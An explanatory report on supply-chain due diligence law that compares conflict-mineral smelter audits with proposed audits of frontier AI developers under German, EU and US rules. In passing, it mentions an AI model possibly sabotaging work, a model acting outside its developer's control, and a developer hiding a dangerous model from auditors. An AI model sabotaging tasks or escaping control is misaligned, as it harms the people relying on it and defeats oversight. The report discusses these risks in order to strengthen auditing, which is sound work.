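High maximum fines mean little if the authority does not investigate. Since October 2025, BAFA has stopped examining companies' reports and has reserved fines for serious violations, in anticipation of an amendment that parliament had not passed. The broadcaster ZDF reported in August 2026 (ZDFheute, *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*) that 83 of the 101 planned posts in BAFA's supply-chain department were filled. Only 38 of the staff worked on supply-chain checks, and two people were running all eight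 of the department's units.

The economics ministry, which supervises BAFA, confirmed the staffing figures. In an internal letter that ZDF obtained, the ministry welcomed the use of the department's staff in other areas. Van Rinsum (2026), in *Pflichten für Unternehmen*, also reported staff shortages and instructions from above. Jannika Jahn, a professor of public law at the University of Trier, told ZDF that a rule-of-law problem arises if the authority no longer has the staff to enforce the law.

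### What a victim can claim

If a fire kills workers at the sewing factory, their families can complain to the clothing company and ask BAFA to investigate. They cannot claim damages merely because the company broke the German Act, which expressly rules out any new civil liability. They can still bring any claim they have under other law, and the Act lets a German trade union or non-governmental organisation conduct the case in its own name on their behalf. This helps people who could not manage a lawsuit in Germany, but it does not strengthen their claim.

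The directive originally required every member state to hold companies liable for damage caused by intentional or negligent breaches of certain duties. Omnibus I deleted this rule. Member states must now ensure full compensation only where a company is already liable under national law for a due diligence failure. Families might therefore have a claim for the same fire and due diligence failure in one member state but not in another.

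Omnibus I also removed the original directive's requirement that member states apply their own liability rules even when foreign law would otherwise govern a claim. Member states may still choose to do so. Otherwise, when an injury happens in Bangladesh, a European court will usually apply Bangladeshi law, which may contain no due diligence duty for foreign buyers. Lawmakers also dropped the requirement to let unions and other organisations bring claims for victims.

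### The proposed German amendment

The German government sent its bill to parliament in October 2025 as Bundestag paper 21/2474. The bill keeps the due diligence duties but would end the duty to publish an annual report and submit it to BAFA. This change would apply retroactively from January 2023, so a company that never filed its early reports would no longer have to do so. Companies would still have to keep internal records.

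The bill also reduces the offences that can lead to a fine to four failures:

- to take preventive measures
- to take remedial measures
- to draw up or carry out a plan for a violation at a supplier
- to set up a complaints procedure

For the first three, a fine would be possible only where human rights are at risk, so purely environmental failures would go unpunished. Skipping the annual risk analysis would also stop being an offence, which would give companies an incentive to skip it, because the duty to take preventive measures begins when the analysis finds a risk. A company could be fined millions for finding a risk and doing nothing about it, but not for failing to do the analysis, even though that would still break the law. BAFA could still order the company to carry out the analysis, but without reports it would have fewer ways of noticing that the analysis was missing.

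Parliament held a first reading of the bill to amend the Act in January 2026. In July the governing coalition agreed to legislate in autumn 2026 to copy the EU rules exactly. Parliament had not voted on the bill by 19 August, according to ZDFheute, so the Act was still in force unamended, although BAFA was already acting in part as if the bill had passed.

It is disputed whether the directive permits this retreat. One clause bars member states from using the directive as a reason to lower existing protection, and a German campaign alliance has commissioned a legal opinion on that clause. But Omnibus I added a sentence allowing states to adjust existing due diligence laws, "in particular their scope", to align them with the directive. That wording seems to allow the government to reduce the number of companies covered. It is less clear whether it would also justify cuts in enforcement that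 the directive does not call for.

### The argument over the cuts

The EU's lawmakers gave three main reasons for Omnibus I. They cited a report on European competitiveness that had called the due diligence framework a major source of regulatory burden. They argued that the largest companies have the most influence over suppliers and the most money to spend on due diligence. And they wanted to protect smaller firms, which are outside the law but receive questionnaires from customers covered by it. A zip maker with 60 employees may have to fill in a different form for each large customer, and most of that effort does not improve anyone's working conditions.

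The German government added that companies in Germany should not carry a heavier burden than competitors elsewhere in Europe while the directive is pending. The National Regulatory Control Council, an independent body that reviews the cost of German legislation, thought the government's bill did far too little. It wanted Germany to adopt the EU's scope immediately and to simplify risk analysis for suppliers in countries with strong legal protection, such as Canada.

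The bill's figures support the council's criticism. The government estimated that ending the reports would save 5,200 companies a total of about €4.1 million a year, or roughly €800 each. It assumed that a high-risk company spends 30 hours on its report and a company without risks spends eight. These figures may be too low, and they exclude the cost of due diligence itself, which is why they are so far below the $540,000 per company estimated for compliance with Section 1502. Even so, if the government's estimate is roughly right, the public is losing its main source of information about what companies do in exchange for a negligible saving. The larger costs come from the duties themselves and depend on how many companies have them.

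Opponents of the cuts object most to the loss of remedy and transparency. The public reports let a union or journalist compare a company's account of a factory with what workers there say. BAFA would also no longer evaluate those reports in its yearly report. Victims lose the prospect of a common right to sue, which could have given companies a reason to carry out due diligence even when regulators were short of staff. That would have mattered particularly in Germany, where little enforcement is now taking place.

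Concentrating on the largest companies is easier to justify than dropping reports, because influence grows with size. But size is a poor guide to danger, since a medium-sized cobalt importer may be connected with far worse abuse than a large chain of opticians. The directive partly acknowledges this problem by requiring the European Commission to review, by July 2031, whether the old thresholds should return and whether high-risk sectors need their own approach. Omnibus I also deleted the directive's duty to adopt a climate transition plan.

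### Whether a model developer is a supplier

An AI buyer, such as the insurer that summarises claims with a model, might already have duties under both laws if it is large enough. The directive expressly includes insurance companies. It would generally not include a ministry or a public hospital, however much AI they buy, because its definition of a company is based on commercial legal forms and regulated financial firms.

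Under the European Union's text, a company's direct business partners include anyone who has a commercial agreement with it "related to the operations, products or services of the company". This covers sellers of server access as well as suppliers of goods, so a developer that sells model access to the insurer is a direct business partner. If the insurer buys through a cloud provider, the cloud provider is the direct partner and the developer is an indirect one, because the developer's work relates to the insurer's services.

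The duty covers only what partners do within the insurer's "chain of activities". Upstream, this means work connected with "the production of goods or the provision of services by that company", including development of the product or service. Handling claims is a central part of providing insurance, so running the model for the insurer qualifies, and training it probably does too. The link is weaker for a chatbot that staff use to draft invitations to a staff party. Its developer would still be a business partner, because the contract relates to the insurer's operations, but the developer's work would hardly relate to providing insurance.

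A more important gap is that the definition covers only work that goes into the insurer's service. It therefore leaves out the model that the developer is training now and has not yet sold, even though the insurer's fees help to pay for it. It also leaves out a powerful model that the developer uses only in-house. A lawyer could argue that one company's safety practices cannot be divided up by model, and that careless testing of the next model is evidence about the current one. That argument would justify questions about the developer's general practices, but it would not clearly make the next model part of the insurer's chain.

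The German definition of a direct supplier is stricter in one respect. It covers only contractual partners whose supplies are necessary to make the company's product or to provide and use its service. An insurer that has rebuilt its claims department around the model can hardly deny that the model is necessary. An insurer testing it on a tenth of its claims, with staff who could do the work themselves, has a good argument that it is not. If the insurer bought the model through a reseller, the developer would be an indirect supplier, and the insurer would have to act only once it had substantiated knowledge of a possible violation.

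The directive could also apply to a frontier developer directly. A developer based outside the EU is covered if its own turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion in two consecutive years. Its duty would then extend to all of its own operations, including training models it never sells. That duty would be wider than any customer's duty towards the developer. Whether it covers catastrophic risk depends on which harms the law recognises.

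### Whether catastrophic AI risk is a protected harm

The directive protects people against "adverse human rights impacts", which it defines as impacts that result from the abuse of certain rights. An annex lists the most important of these rights, beginning with the right to life. An AI system that contributed to mass death would affect that right. Such an event also closely fits the directive's definition of a severe impact, which refers to harm to human life, the number of people affected and whether they can be restored to their earlier situation.

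The duty to act also covers potential harm. A mining company cannot ignore a cracked dam above a village because the dam is still standing. Similarly, a developer that releases a model with known weaknesses in its protection against biological misuse may be creating a potential impact on the right to life. This is a credible argument, and the best legal one, for including catastrophic risk in due diligence.

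One difficulty is the word "abuse". If a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, the terrorist does the killing and is not a business partner of the insurer. The insurer's duty would then depend on showing that the developer's carelessness was itself an abuse of the right to life. That is easier to argue when the developer knew of a specific flaw than when it trained a lawful model with the usual precautions. It is also easier when the danger comes from the developer's own system acting outside the developer's control, since the harm then does not depend on a criminal's act.

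The other difficulty is that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. The in-depth assessment applies to areas where harm is "most likely to occur and most severe", so read literally, a harm must rank high on both counts. Omnibus I's recitals add that companies should not have to request information from partners where they have found no "likely and severe" risks. An insurer could classify an AI catastrophe as extremely severe but not shown to be likely, focus on the wages of data labellers, and have a good defence if the authority objected. The OECD's guidance would support this defence less, because it gives severity more weight than likelihood for human rights.

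A lasting loss of human control that did not kill anyone would be even harder to bring under the directive, because the annex lists no right to remain in control of technology. A lawyer might cite peoples' right to self-determination, which appears in the human rights treaties that the annex refers to. But for a right outside the main list, the directive requires that a company be capable of abusing it, that the abuse directly impair a protected legal interest, and that the buyer could reasonably have foreseen the risk. A court would have to accept a novel argument on each point.

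The German Act is even narrower. It ties human rights risks to specific prohibitions, such as those on child labour, forced labour, unsafe workplaces and unlawful evictions, and requires a sufficient probability that a violation is imminent. A general clause covers other conduct that could directly impair a protected right in a particularly serious way, but only if the conduct is obviously unlawful. Training and selling a frontier model is lawful, so the clause would be unlikely to apply unless a developer was openly breaking safety rules.

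The old French law has the most suitable wording because it refers simply to serious harm to people's health and safety. But it covers a supplier's activities only where they are connected with the commercial relationship, so a French insurer would have the same difficulty with models it does not buy.

These laws do cover more familiar harms in the AI supply chain. If a contractor that prepares training data for the insurer's model withholds its workers' wages, both laws can apply, subject to their rules on indirect suppliers. An insurer that treats its AI contract like one for ordinary office software and leaves it out of its risk analysis may therefore already be making a legal mistake.

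The directive could also hinder an insurer that did want to investigate catastrophic risk. A developer may refuse to disclose trade secrets, except for the identity of its business partners and essential information the insurer needs to identify harm. It never has to disclose classified information or anything that would endanger a state's essential security interests, which could include some test results on biological or cyber weapons. The extra limit on questions to partners with fewer than 5,000 employees was meant to spare small firms, but it ignores revenue, so a frontier developer with a small staff could benefit too. Five years between regular reviews is also very long for AI, although the insurer must review sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe new risks have arisen.

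Member states have limited freedom to close these gaps. Omnibus I bars national laws from departing from the directive's core rules on finding, preventing and ending harm. States may still adopt stricter or more specific rules for "specific products, services or situations", and one reason the recitals give is "emerging specific risks for which due diligence obligations might be important". A national duty for companies that buy access to the most capable AI models could plausibly fit that description, but a duty covering the entire software industry probably could not, because the same recital excludes national due diligence rules for a whole sector.

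## Auditing the few companies in the middle of the chain

Companies that report on conflict minerals rely on audits of smelters and refiners, the plants that turn ore into metal, because there are far fewer of them than mines or manufacturers.

Miners dig coltan, a tantalum ore, at many small sites in Central Africa, and the metal ends up in phones, laptops and cars sold under hundreds of brands. *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, identified eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan exports between January 2023 and September 2025. Six are in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand.

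Smelters are also the last companies that can find out where the ore came from, because a smelter may melt ore from a dozen mines together, and nobody can separate the sources afterwards. According to the Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RMI Critical Minerals Webinar Slides* (2026), manufacturers together have leverage over smelters, but less over companies further up the chain. The minerals trade calls this stage a "pinch point", and the OECD's general term is "control point".

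### How a smelter gets onto the list

The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an association of companies that use these metals, runs the leading audit programme, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP). A smelter requests an audit, often because its customers want one, and an outside firm carries it out. The auditor compares the smelter's due diligence with the OECD's guidance on minerals. The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *How does the RMAP audit work?* lists what the auditor examines:

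- the sourcing policy and the managers responsible for it
- the plant's controls on the material it takes in
- the records it uses to trace ore and determine its origin
- how it identifies and manages risks in its supply chain
- what it publishes about its due diligence

This audit, like the one in the SEC's original rule, mainly checks procedures and does not trace each load of ore to a mine. If the smelter buys from a high-risk area, it must assess whether the mine could plausibly have produced the ore, and the auditor reviews that assessment.

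RMI adds each smelter that passes to its public list of conformant plants. The scanner company described under Section 1502 would send its capacitor supplier the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, the industry's standard questionnaire. The supplier would fill in the names of the smelters it uses, partly from templates that its own suppliers have completed. The scanner company, or a contractor it hires, would then check the answers for gaps and contradictions and compare the names with RMI's list. If a smelter isn't on the list, the company could ask the supplier to get it audited or stop using it.

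The template saves the capacitor supplier from answering a different questionnaire for every customer. But it passes on only the names of smelters and their audit status, so everyone further down the chain relies on the audit being right. NetApp, an American data storage company, lists support for industry associations that audit smelters as one of the five parts of its due diligence. The EU recognised RMAP in 2025, so importers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Conflict Minerals Regulation.

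The industry that needs the metal therefore pays for much of the checking. It also helps write the rules. The Responsible Minerals Initiative develops its standards with industry experts and metal associations, although it consults the public on major revisions. Manufacturers want a list strict enough to protect them from scandal but long enough to leave them with suppliers.

### Smuggled coltan from Rubaya

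The mines around Rubaya, a town in North Kivu, supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. The M23 rebels captured the mines in April 2024 and now tax the coltan that leaves. The UN estimates that the tax brings in $800,000 a month.

Global Witness spent a year following the ore. Traders take it by motorbike and car past M23 checkpoints, where they show receipts for the tax, and across the border into Rwanda. In Kigali, exporters often mix it with coltan mined in Rwanda. Trucks carry the mixture to ports such as Dar es Salaam, and ships take it to the smelters.

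The ore is also labelled conflict-free along the way. Most Rwandan exporters have used ITSCI, a scheme that puts numbered tags on bags of ore supposedly free of links to conflict. Four traders told Global Witness that smuggled coltan they sold to ITSCI members received these tags. One smuggler said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. Rwanda's official coltan exports in 2025 were more than 2.5 times their 2021 level.

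All eight smelters passed RMAP audits in 2024 and 2025. Seven of the audits covered at least part of the period when M23 held the mines. Global Witness concluded that at least four of the smelters had probably processed coltan from Rubaya. The audit reports on two smelters indicated that neither bought from high-risk areas, although Global Witness had evidence that both bought Rwandan coltan during the period under review.

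The auditors lacked the information to do better. An auditor could detect smuggled ore from sales records by comparing everything sold as a mine's output with what the mine can produce. But a Rwandan mining company may supply several smelters, and each smelter's auditor usually sees only that smelter's purchases. Suppose a mine can produce 10 tonnes a month, and an exporter sells three smelters 8 tonnes each per month as that mine's ore. Each auditor sees a plausible 8 tonnes, and nobody notices that at least 14 of the 24 tonnes came from somewhere else.

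German scientists developed a laboratory test that could help by identifying an ore's origin from its chemical composition, but Rwanda has questioned its reliability and refused to use it.

Those accused dispute much of this. RMI rejected as unfounded the claim that its audits cannot ensure smelters are conflict-free. It said a shipment could fall outside the period an auditor had examined because of long delays between mining and delivery, which in at least one case included more than 12 months in a warehouse. It also said many of the data points came from before the conflict escalated. Three of the Chinese smelters denied sourcing conflict material. ITSCI doubted the UN's estimate that smugglers took 120 tonnes a month into Rwanda from May 2024, because the amount of tantalum ore it tagged that year had risen by only 300 tonnes. Global Witness replied that smuggling was already high in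 2023, the year used for comparison.

Global Witness relies heavily on customs data and interviews with smugglers, so its case against any one smelter may be wrong. Its explanation of why the audits miss smuggled ore is stronger, because an auditor who cannot see a mine's total sales cannot check them, and shipping delays do not change that. Ulba, the smelter in Kazakhstan, confirmed that it had bought coltan from East Rise Corporation, a trader that the US Treasury sanctioned in August 2025 for dealing in conflict minerals. Ulba denies that its purchases were linked to the conflict and says it stopped buying from the region in May 2024.

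None of this proves that the industry's money corrupted the auditors. They could have been entirely honest and still have missed the ore.

Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Sony and Toyota are among the companies that list smelters that, according to Global Witness, processed coltan from Rubaya. This does not show that the metal reached their products, since a supplier's answers usually cover all the smelters it uses. But some companies' replies show how much they rely on the audits. Samsung said it had no concerns about its dealings with one of the Chinese smelters and cited that smelter's RMI audit. Ericsson pointed out that the smelters were conformant but promised to review the cases. Apple had gone further as the fighting escalated, telling its suppliers that their smelters must stop buying the four minerals from Congo and Rwanda because it was concerned that industry certification could no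 longer provide the due diligence required.

### The OECD's case for control points in AI

In its 2026 guidance, the OECD applies the idea of control points to AI, defining them as key points of "visibility, leverage or transformation" in the development or trade of a product. A control point typically consists of relatively few companies that deal, directly or indirectly, with many others, and regulators and auditors already examine those companies or soon will. The guidance lists chipmakers, very large online platforms and foundation models as possible examples. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies build products on, so frontier developers belong in this group.

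The main argument for checking these companies is efficiency. If a buyer establishes that a control point does proper due diligence of its own, the buyer has "some comfort" that someone has found and dealt with the risks further up the chain, and does not have to examine every company there in detail. An insurer could ask whether the developer of its AI model checks the pay of data labellers and the security of its cloud provider, instead of investigating each labelling contractor and data centre itself. The OECD suggests that buyers write due diligence requirements into contracts, share information about suppliers confidentially or set up industry-wide schemes.

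If 1,000 insurers each questioned the same five developers, the developers would have to answer 5,000 inquiries, most of them from people unable to judge the answers. One good audit of each developer could replace nearly all of those inquiries.

A smelter is a useful place to check for harm at the mines because the minerals pass through it. For catastrophic risk from a frontier model, however, much of the danger comes from the developer's own decisions about training, testing and security. An auditor at the developer can therefore examine the source of the risk directly, without relying on tags from a distant mine, but has to judge the developer's own conduct as well as whether it checks its suppliers.

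### What an auditor would examine at a frontier developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for such an audit. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and assess its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. For catastrophic risk, their work would cover five areas.

**Danger testing.** Before a release, developers test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. An auditor can repeat a sample of those tests to check whether the developer ran them as described and reported the bad results too. The auditor also needs to test a version without safeguards, because a criminal may find a way around them. Models that staff use internally need the same checks, since they may be more capable than the models the company sells and have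 broader access to its systems.

The audit should cover the security of a model's weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A developer may protect its public service well and still leave its research computers exposed, so the auditor has to look at both. Hired specialists can do part of this work by trying to break in.

To check a developer's incident reporting, an auditor can read its internal records of past incidents, ask staff about them, and compare both with what the developer told the authorities.

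To assess governance, the auditor asks who can stop a release and whether anyone has ever done so. Minutes and decision logs provide some evidence, and the auditor may learn from interviews that managers pressed a safety team to approve a model early.

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, in which they promise to test their models for particular dangerous capabilities and to take specified steps when a model has them. The auditor can check each promise against the records for a particular release.

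Under the proposal, auditors would have to examine the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one model can still be misleading about the developer. The best-known product may be well controlled while an unreleased model is not. A developer can also make an audited model more dangerous without retraining it, for instance by connecting it to new tools or loosening a filter. A company-wide audit would therefore include models the developer has not sold, which the German and EU laws largely do not cover.

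Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. Their cost figures are rough estimates, and their dates for the upper levels depend on someone investing in the necessary methods soon.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, through an interface with extra settings, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
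| 2. Moderate | Months | Several systems in more depth, training and decision records, staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, including their weights, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of that, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

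In a level 1 audit, the auditor largely trusts what the developer says about anything outside the tests. A level 2 audit can uncover sloppiness and selective reporting, but probably not deliberate fraud. Only a level 4 audit would detect a determined attempt to hide a dangerous model. The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

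### The outside auditing that exists

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he explains that the think tank aims to work out how to make auditing effective and universal. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. The same article suggested that business customers and insurers could push developers towards audits even if no law did. AI buyers would then play the role that electronics makers have played for smelters.

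Hardly any such auditing existed in December 2025, by the standards of Brundage and colleagues. Outside evaluators mostly tested models for dangerous abilities and seldom looked at a developer's management or safety culture. A few assessments were more thorough. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits. OpenAI and Anthropic had also assessed each other's models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States had tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

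In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. This duty begins in January 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the developer's safety framework must also cover risks from models it uses internally, and the law sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results.

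Two California laws signed in September 2026 provide for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Only registered auditors will be allowed to offer AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

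The federal government prefers voluntary promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit itself is unfinished.

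No developer pays government testers, but an administration that favours cooperation with the industry could still put pressure on their findings. Staff at the US testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### What auditors get to see, and who pays them

In late 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer. They could send a model questions and read its answers, but could not inspect its weights or the company's records. A few received early versions or internal documents. Each developer negotiated its own confidential contract and could influence when testing took place, what it covered and what the evaluator published. Some developers did not name the evaluators they had used.

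Developers have reason to be cautious about giving auditors access, because model weights are valuable and some test results could help a terrorist. Other industries handle similar problems by letting auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, under contracts with penalties for leaks. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They also recommend publishing a short version of the findings and giving the full report to the developer's board and sometimes the regulator. An AI buyer would usually see only the short version.

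How auditors should be paid is less settled. Evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for money, and even an auditor paid the same fee whatever the result may hope to be hired again. The usual warning is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor approved accounts that hid enormous losses.

The small number of frontier developers makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Rules for other auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An audit firm that worked only for five developers, each paying equal fees, would receive 20% from each. It would need at least seven such clients to stay below the 15% limit. The firm could reduce its dependence on each developer by taking on other work, but many of the people with the right expertise also own shares in the developers. The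 proposal would bar lead auditors from holding such shares and require everyone else on the audit to declare theirs.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards auditors no longer being paid directly by the companies they audit, which they consider essential at level 3. The fees should not be an obstacle, since a $1 million audit would cost a developer just above the Illinois threshold about 0.2% of its revenue.

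### Knowing the source and judging the conduct

A model's origin is much easier to establish than that of tantalum, which is hard to trace once metal from different sources has been blended in a furnace. An insurer normally knows which developer trained its model, because the contract or the reseller's documents name the developer. A reseller might switch between several models, or a developer might replace one without notice, but auditors are working on statistical signatures that could confirm whether the model in use is the one they tested.

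The check that failed at Rubaya, comparing a mine's output with its sales, could also be easier for auditors to do with an AI developer. They would compare the developer's computing power with the training it discloses. If its chips could have done much more work than its records show, it may have trained a model that it did not disclose. The check could be easier because one developer holds most of the figures for its own computers, while a mine's figures are scattered among competing smelters. However, nobody can yet do this accounting reliably, and at the lower levels of assurance an auditor still has to trust what the developer reports.

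Judging whether an AI developer has done enough is harder than judging whether a smelter has. In mineral supply chains, the rule on armed groups is fairly clear. Even ITSCI (2026), in its reply to Global Witness, accepted that buyers cannot mitigate risks involving such groups and should disengage. Frontier AI has no accepted audit criteria, and nobody knows how much testing makes a model safe enough to release. The systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

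An auditor can avoid part of this difficulty by asking only whether the developer followed its own safety framework, but even that can be contentious. When critics accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required, the company replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts found the wording clear, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* in the newsletter Model Republic, but no independent body could settle the matter before the release. Google promises in its framework to run an evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new" capabilities. In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test where its Gemini 3 Pro model had scored 31.1%.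 An auditor would have to decide whether a higher test score amounts to a new capability.

A developer could also pass an audit by promising little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and do not make clear who makes decisions. An audit like the one in Illinois may confirm that a company followed weak rules, much as RMAP auditors confirmed that smelters had procedures in place while smuggled ore was probably passing through them.

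Samsung's answer about its smelter is therefore a warning for AI buyers. An insurer that relies on its developer's audit needs to know which systems the auditor examined, at what level and how long ago. The findings of a level 1 audit could be out of date within weeks.

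## What the laws changed in practice

Section 1502 changed how many companies buy minerals, but none of the main studies shows that it reduced violence in eastern Congo overall. Several link it to more violence around gold mines, although researchers disagree about how much of the increase the law caused. There is much less evidence on the newer European laws.

### The GAO's comparison

Congress required the GAO to assess whether the SEC's rule promoted peace and security in the region. For its final report, in October 2024, the GAO analysed records of violence in eastern Congo from July 2004 to December 2022.

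The law affected the whole area at once, so the GAO had no untouched region for comparison. Instead, it compared territories (districts equivalent to US counties) where the law should have mattered most with those where it should have mattered less. The more exposed territories were those in three provinces where Congo's president banned small-scale mining in September 2010, plus others with a mine inside the conflict zones that the US State Department mapped in 2011. If violence followed similar trends in both groups until Congress passed the law in July 2010, and then diverged, the law could be the reason. The model also accounted for mineral prices, rainfall, and earlier and nearby violence.

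The GAO found no evidence that violence had become rarer or less widespread. In exposed territories with an average number of small gold mines, it linked the rule to a 43% to 95% increase, compared with the average before the law, in the chance of at least one violent event in a given month. It found no such increase around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines.

This measure counts a month with one attack the same as a month with twenty, so it shows how widespread violence is better than how much of it there is. GAO staff told the SEC that they used "spread" to mean a similar amount of violence over a larger area. Only some versions of the analysis also showed more violent events around gold mines.

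The GAO estimated what would have happened in eight neighbouring countries without the rule by building an artificial comparison country for each. It found that the rule had probably made no difference to violence there.

*The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same model and data as the GAO and put the increase in violence around gold mines at 69%. Its authors work for the US government, and the paper is too close to the GAO's analysis to count as independent confirmation. But it also tested whether better reporting could explain some of the apparent rise in violence. A new local monitoring group was the only source for 6% of recorded violent events in 2017 and 38% in 2018. Removing the events that only this group had recorded barely changed the result for gold mines.

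### The SEC's objections

The SEC's staff sent the GAO a long, critical letter, which the GAO published with its replies. The staff first objected to the starting date. The SEC adopted its rule in 2012 and companies filed their first reports in 2014, so the rule could hardly have caused violence in 2011. The GAO replied that companies and governments began to react as soon as Congress passed the law. This is a good answer if the question is what the whole policy did, but it means the results cannot show what the published reports achieved.

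The SEC's stronger objection to the comparison between territories was that other events hit the exposed territories particularly hard, including the M23 rebellion of 2012 and 2013, which was concentrated around Goma. The model might count violence that the rebels would have committed anyway as an effect of the law. It also could not rule out that violence would have risen even more without the law.

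The GAO pointed out that studies covering different periods had all found more violence in exposed territories with gold mines, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the studies used much the same set of exposed territories and all included data from 2012. The GAO's own list of territories is a better defence of the finding, since it shows no small-scale gold mines in Goma or the surrounding territory of Nyiragongo. Fighting there could have raised violence in the exposed territories generally, but it does not directly explain why violence rose more where there was more gold.

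The SEC also suspected that outside attention after 2010 had improved reporting from mining areas. The GAO kept its findings but softened its language. Its final report describes an "association" between the rule and the spread of violence, whereas Rockmore and colleagues write that the law contributed to it.

### Looting and battles over gold

In *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), Parker and Vadheim introduced the method that the GAO later used. Using records covering 659 mines from 2004 to 2012, they found that armed groups looted civilians more often after the law, and that battles shifted from areas with tin, tantalum and tungsten towards areas with gold.

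They explained this with the economist Mancur Olson's idea of the "stationary bandit". An armed group that expects to control a mine for years has a reason to tax the miners moderately and protect them from other groups, so that it can keep taxing them. If buyers abandon the mine's tin, the group loses that reason and may earn more by robbing villages or fighting another group for a gold mine.

Two years is a short time over which to judge a law, since armed groups might respond with violence at first and weaken later as their money ran out. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, therefore extended the records to 2015 and used a newer survey covering 2,282 mines. The mines in the original sample may have been unusually easy to reach, and so unusually likely to be affected by the law.

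Before the law, an exposed territory had at least one battle in 12.7% of months on average. Afterwards, that share rose by an estimated 1.2 percentage points for every ten gold mines in the territory. The average exposed territory had 46.8 gold mines, which implies an increase of 5.6 points, or 44% of the original level. By the same calculation, looting rose by 51% and violence against civilians by 28%. In the quarter of exposed territories with the most gold mines, battles rose by 135%.

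Looting, battles and violence against civilians did not rise significantly in exposed territories without gold mines, and weak evidence suggested that looting fell where there were more tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. Data from the longer period therefore supported Parker and Vadheim's finding about gold, but gave less support to the idea that the law had made the whole region more violent.

Jeffrey Bloem's 2023 study, *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*, examined conflict in the wider Great Lakes region of Africa. According to the GAO's summary, Bloem found that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in Congo through 2016.

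### Evidence of benefits

*The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results. The share of certified smelters among the sources companies reported rose gradually after 2014, and rose more at companies whose reports outsiders downloaded more often. When a smelter gained certification, about 23 more companies listed it as a source. This is some of the best evidence that disclosure can influence companies through their reputation. Maciá (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, noted that few studies had tested whether such disclosures put any pressure on companies.

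A company that switches to a certified smelter may still be buying metal that funded an armed group, as the smuggled coltan from Rubaya shows. Baik and colleagues therefore also studied violence. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 kilometres across, and compared the years before and after companies began to file reports. They then checked whether mining areas in Congo and its neighbours had changed differently from non-mining areas there, and whether the same gap had appeared in the rest of Africa. By this measure, the number of conflicts in the mining areas covered by the law fell by about 35% relative to other areas.

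Baik and colleagues warned in a footnote that the relative drop in violence may mean that violence stayed roughly stable in the covered mining areas while it rose in mining areas elsewhere. Their map also showed only large industrial mines, whereas armed groups interfere mostly with small mines.

A separate analysis of small mines in eastern Congo linked tin, tantalum and tungsten mines to a 22.8% lower chance of conflict in an exposed territory with an average number of them, and linked gold mines to a higher chance. But in the same model, conflict had become 10.7 percentage points more likely in exposed territories generally. An average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines seems to have offset 8.2 points of that increase, leaving about 2.5 points even before counting any gold mines.

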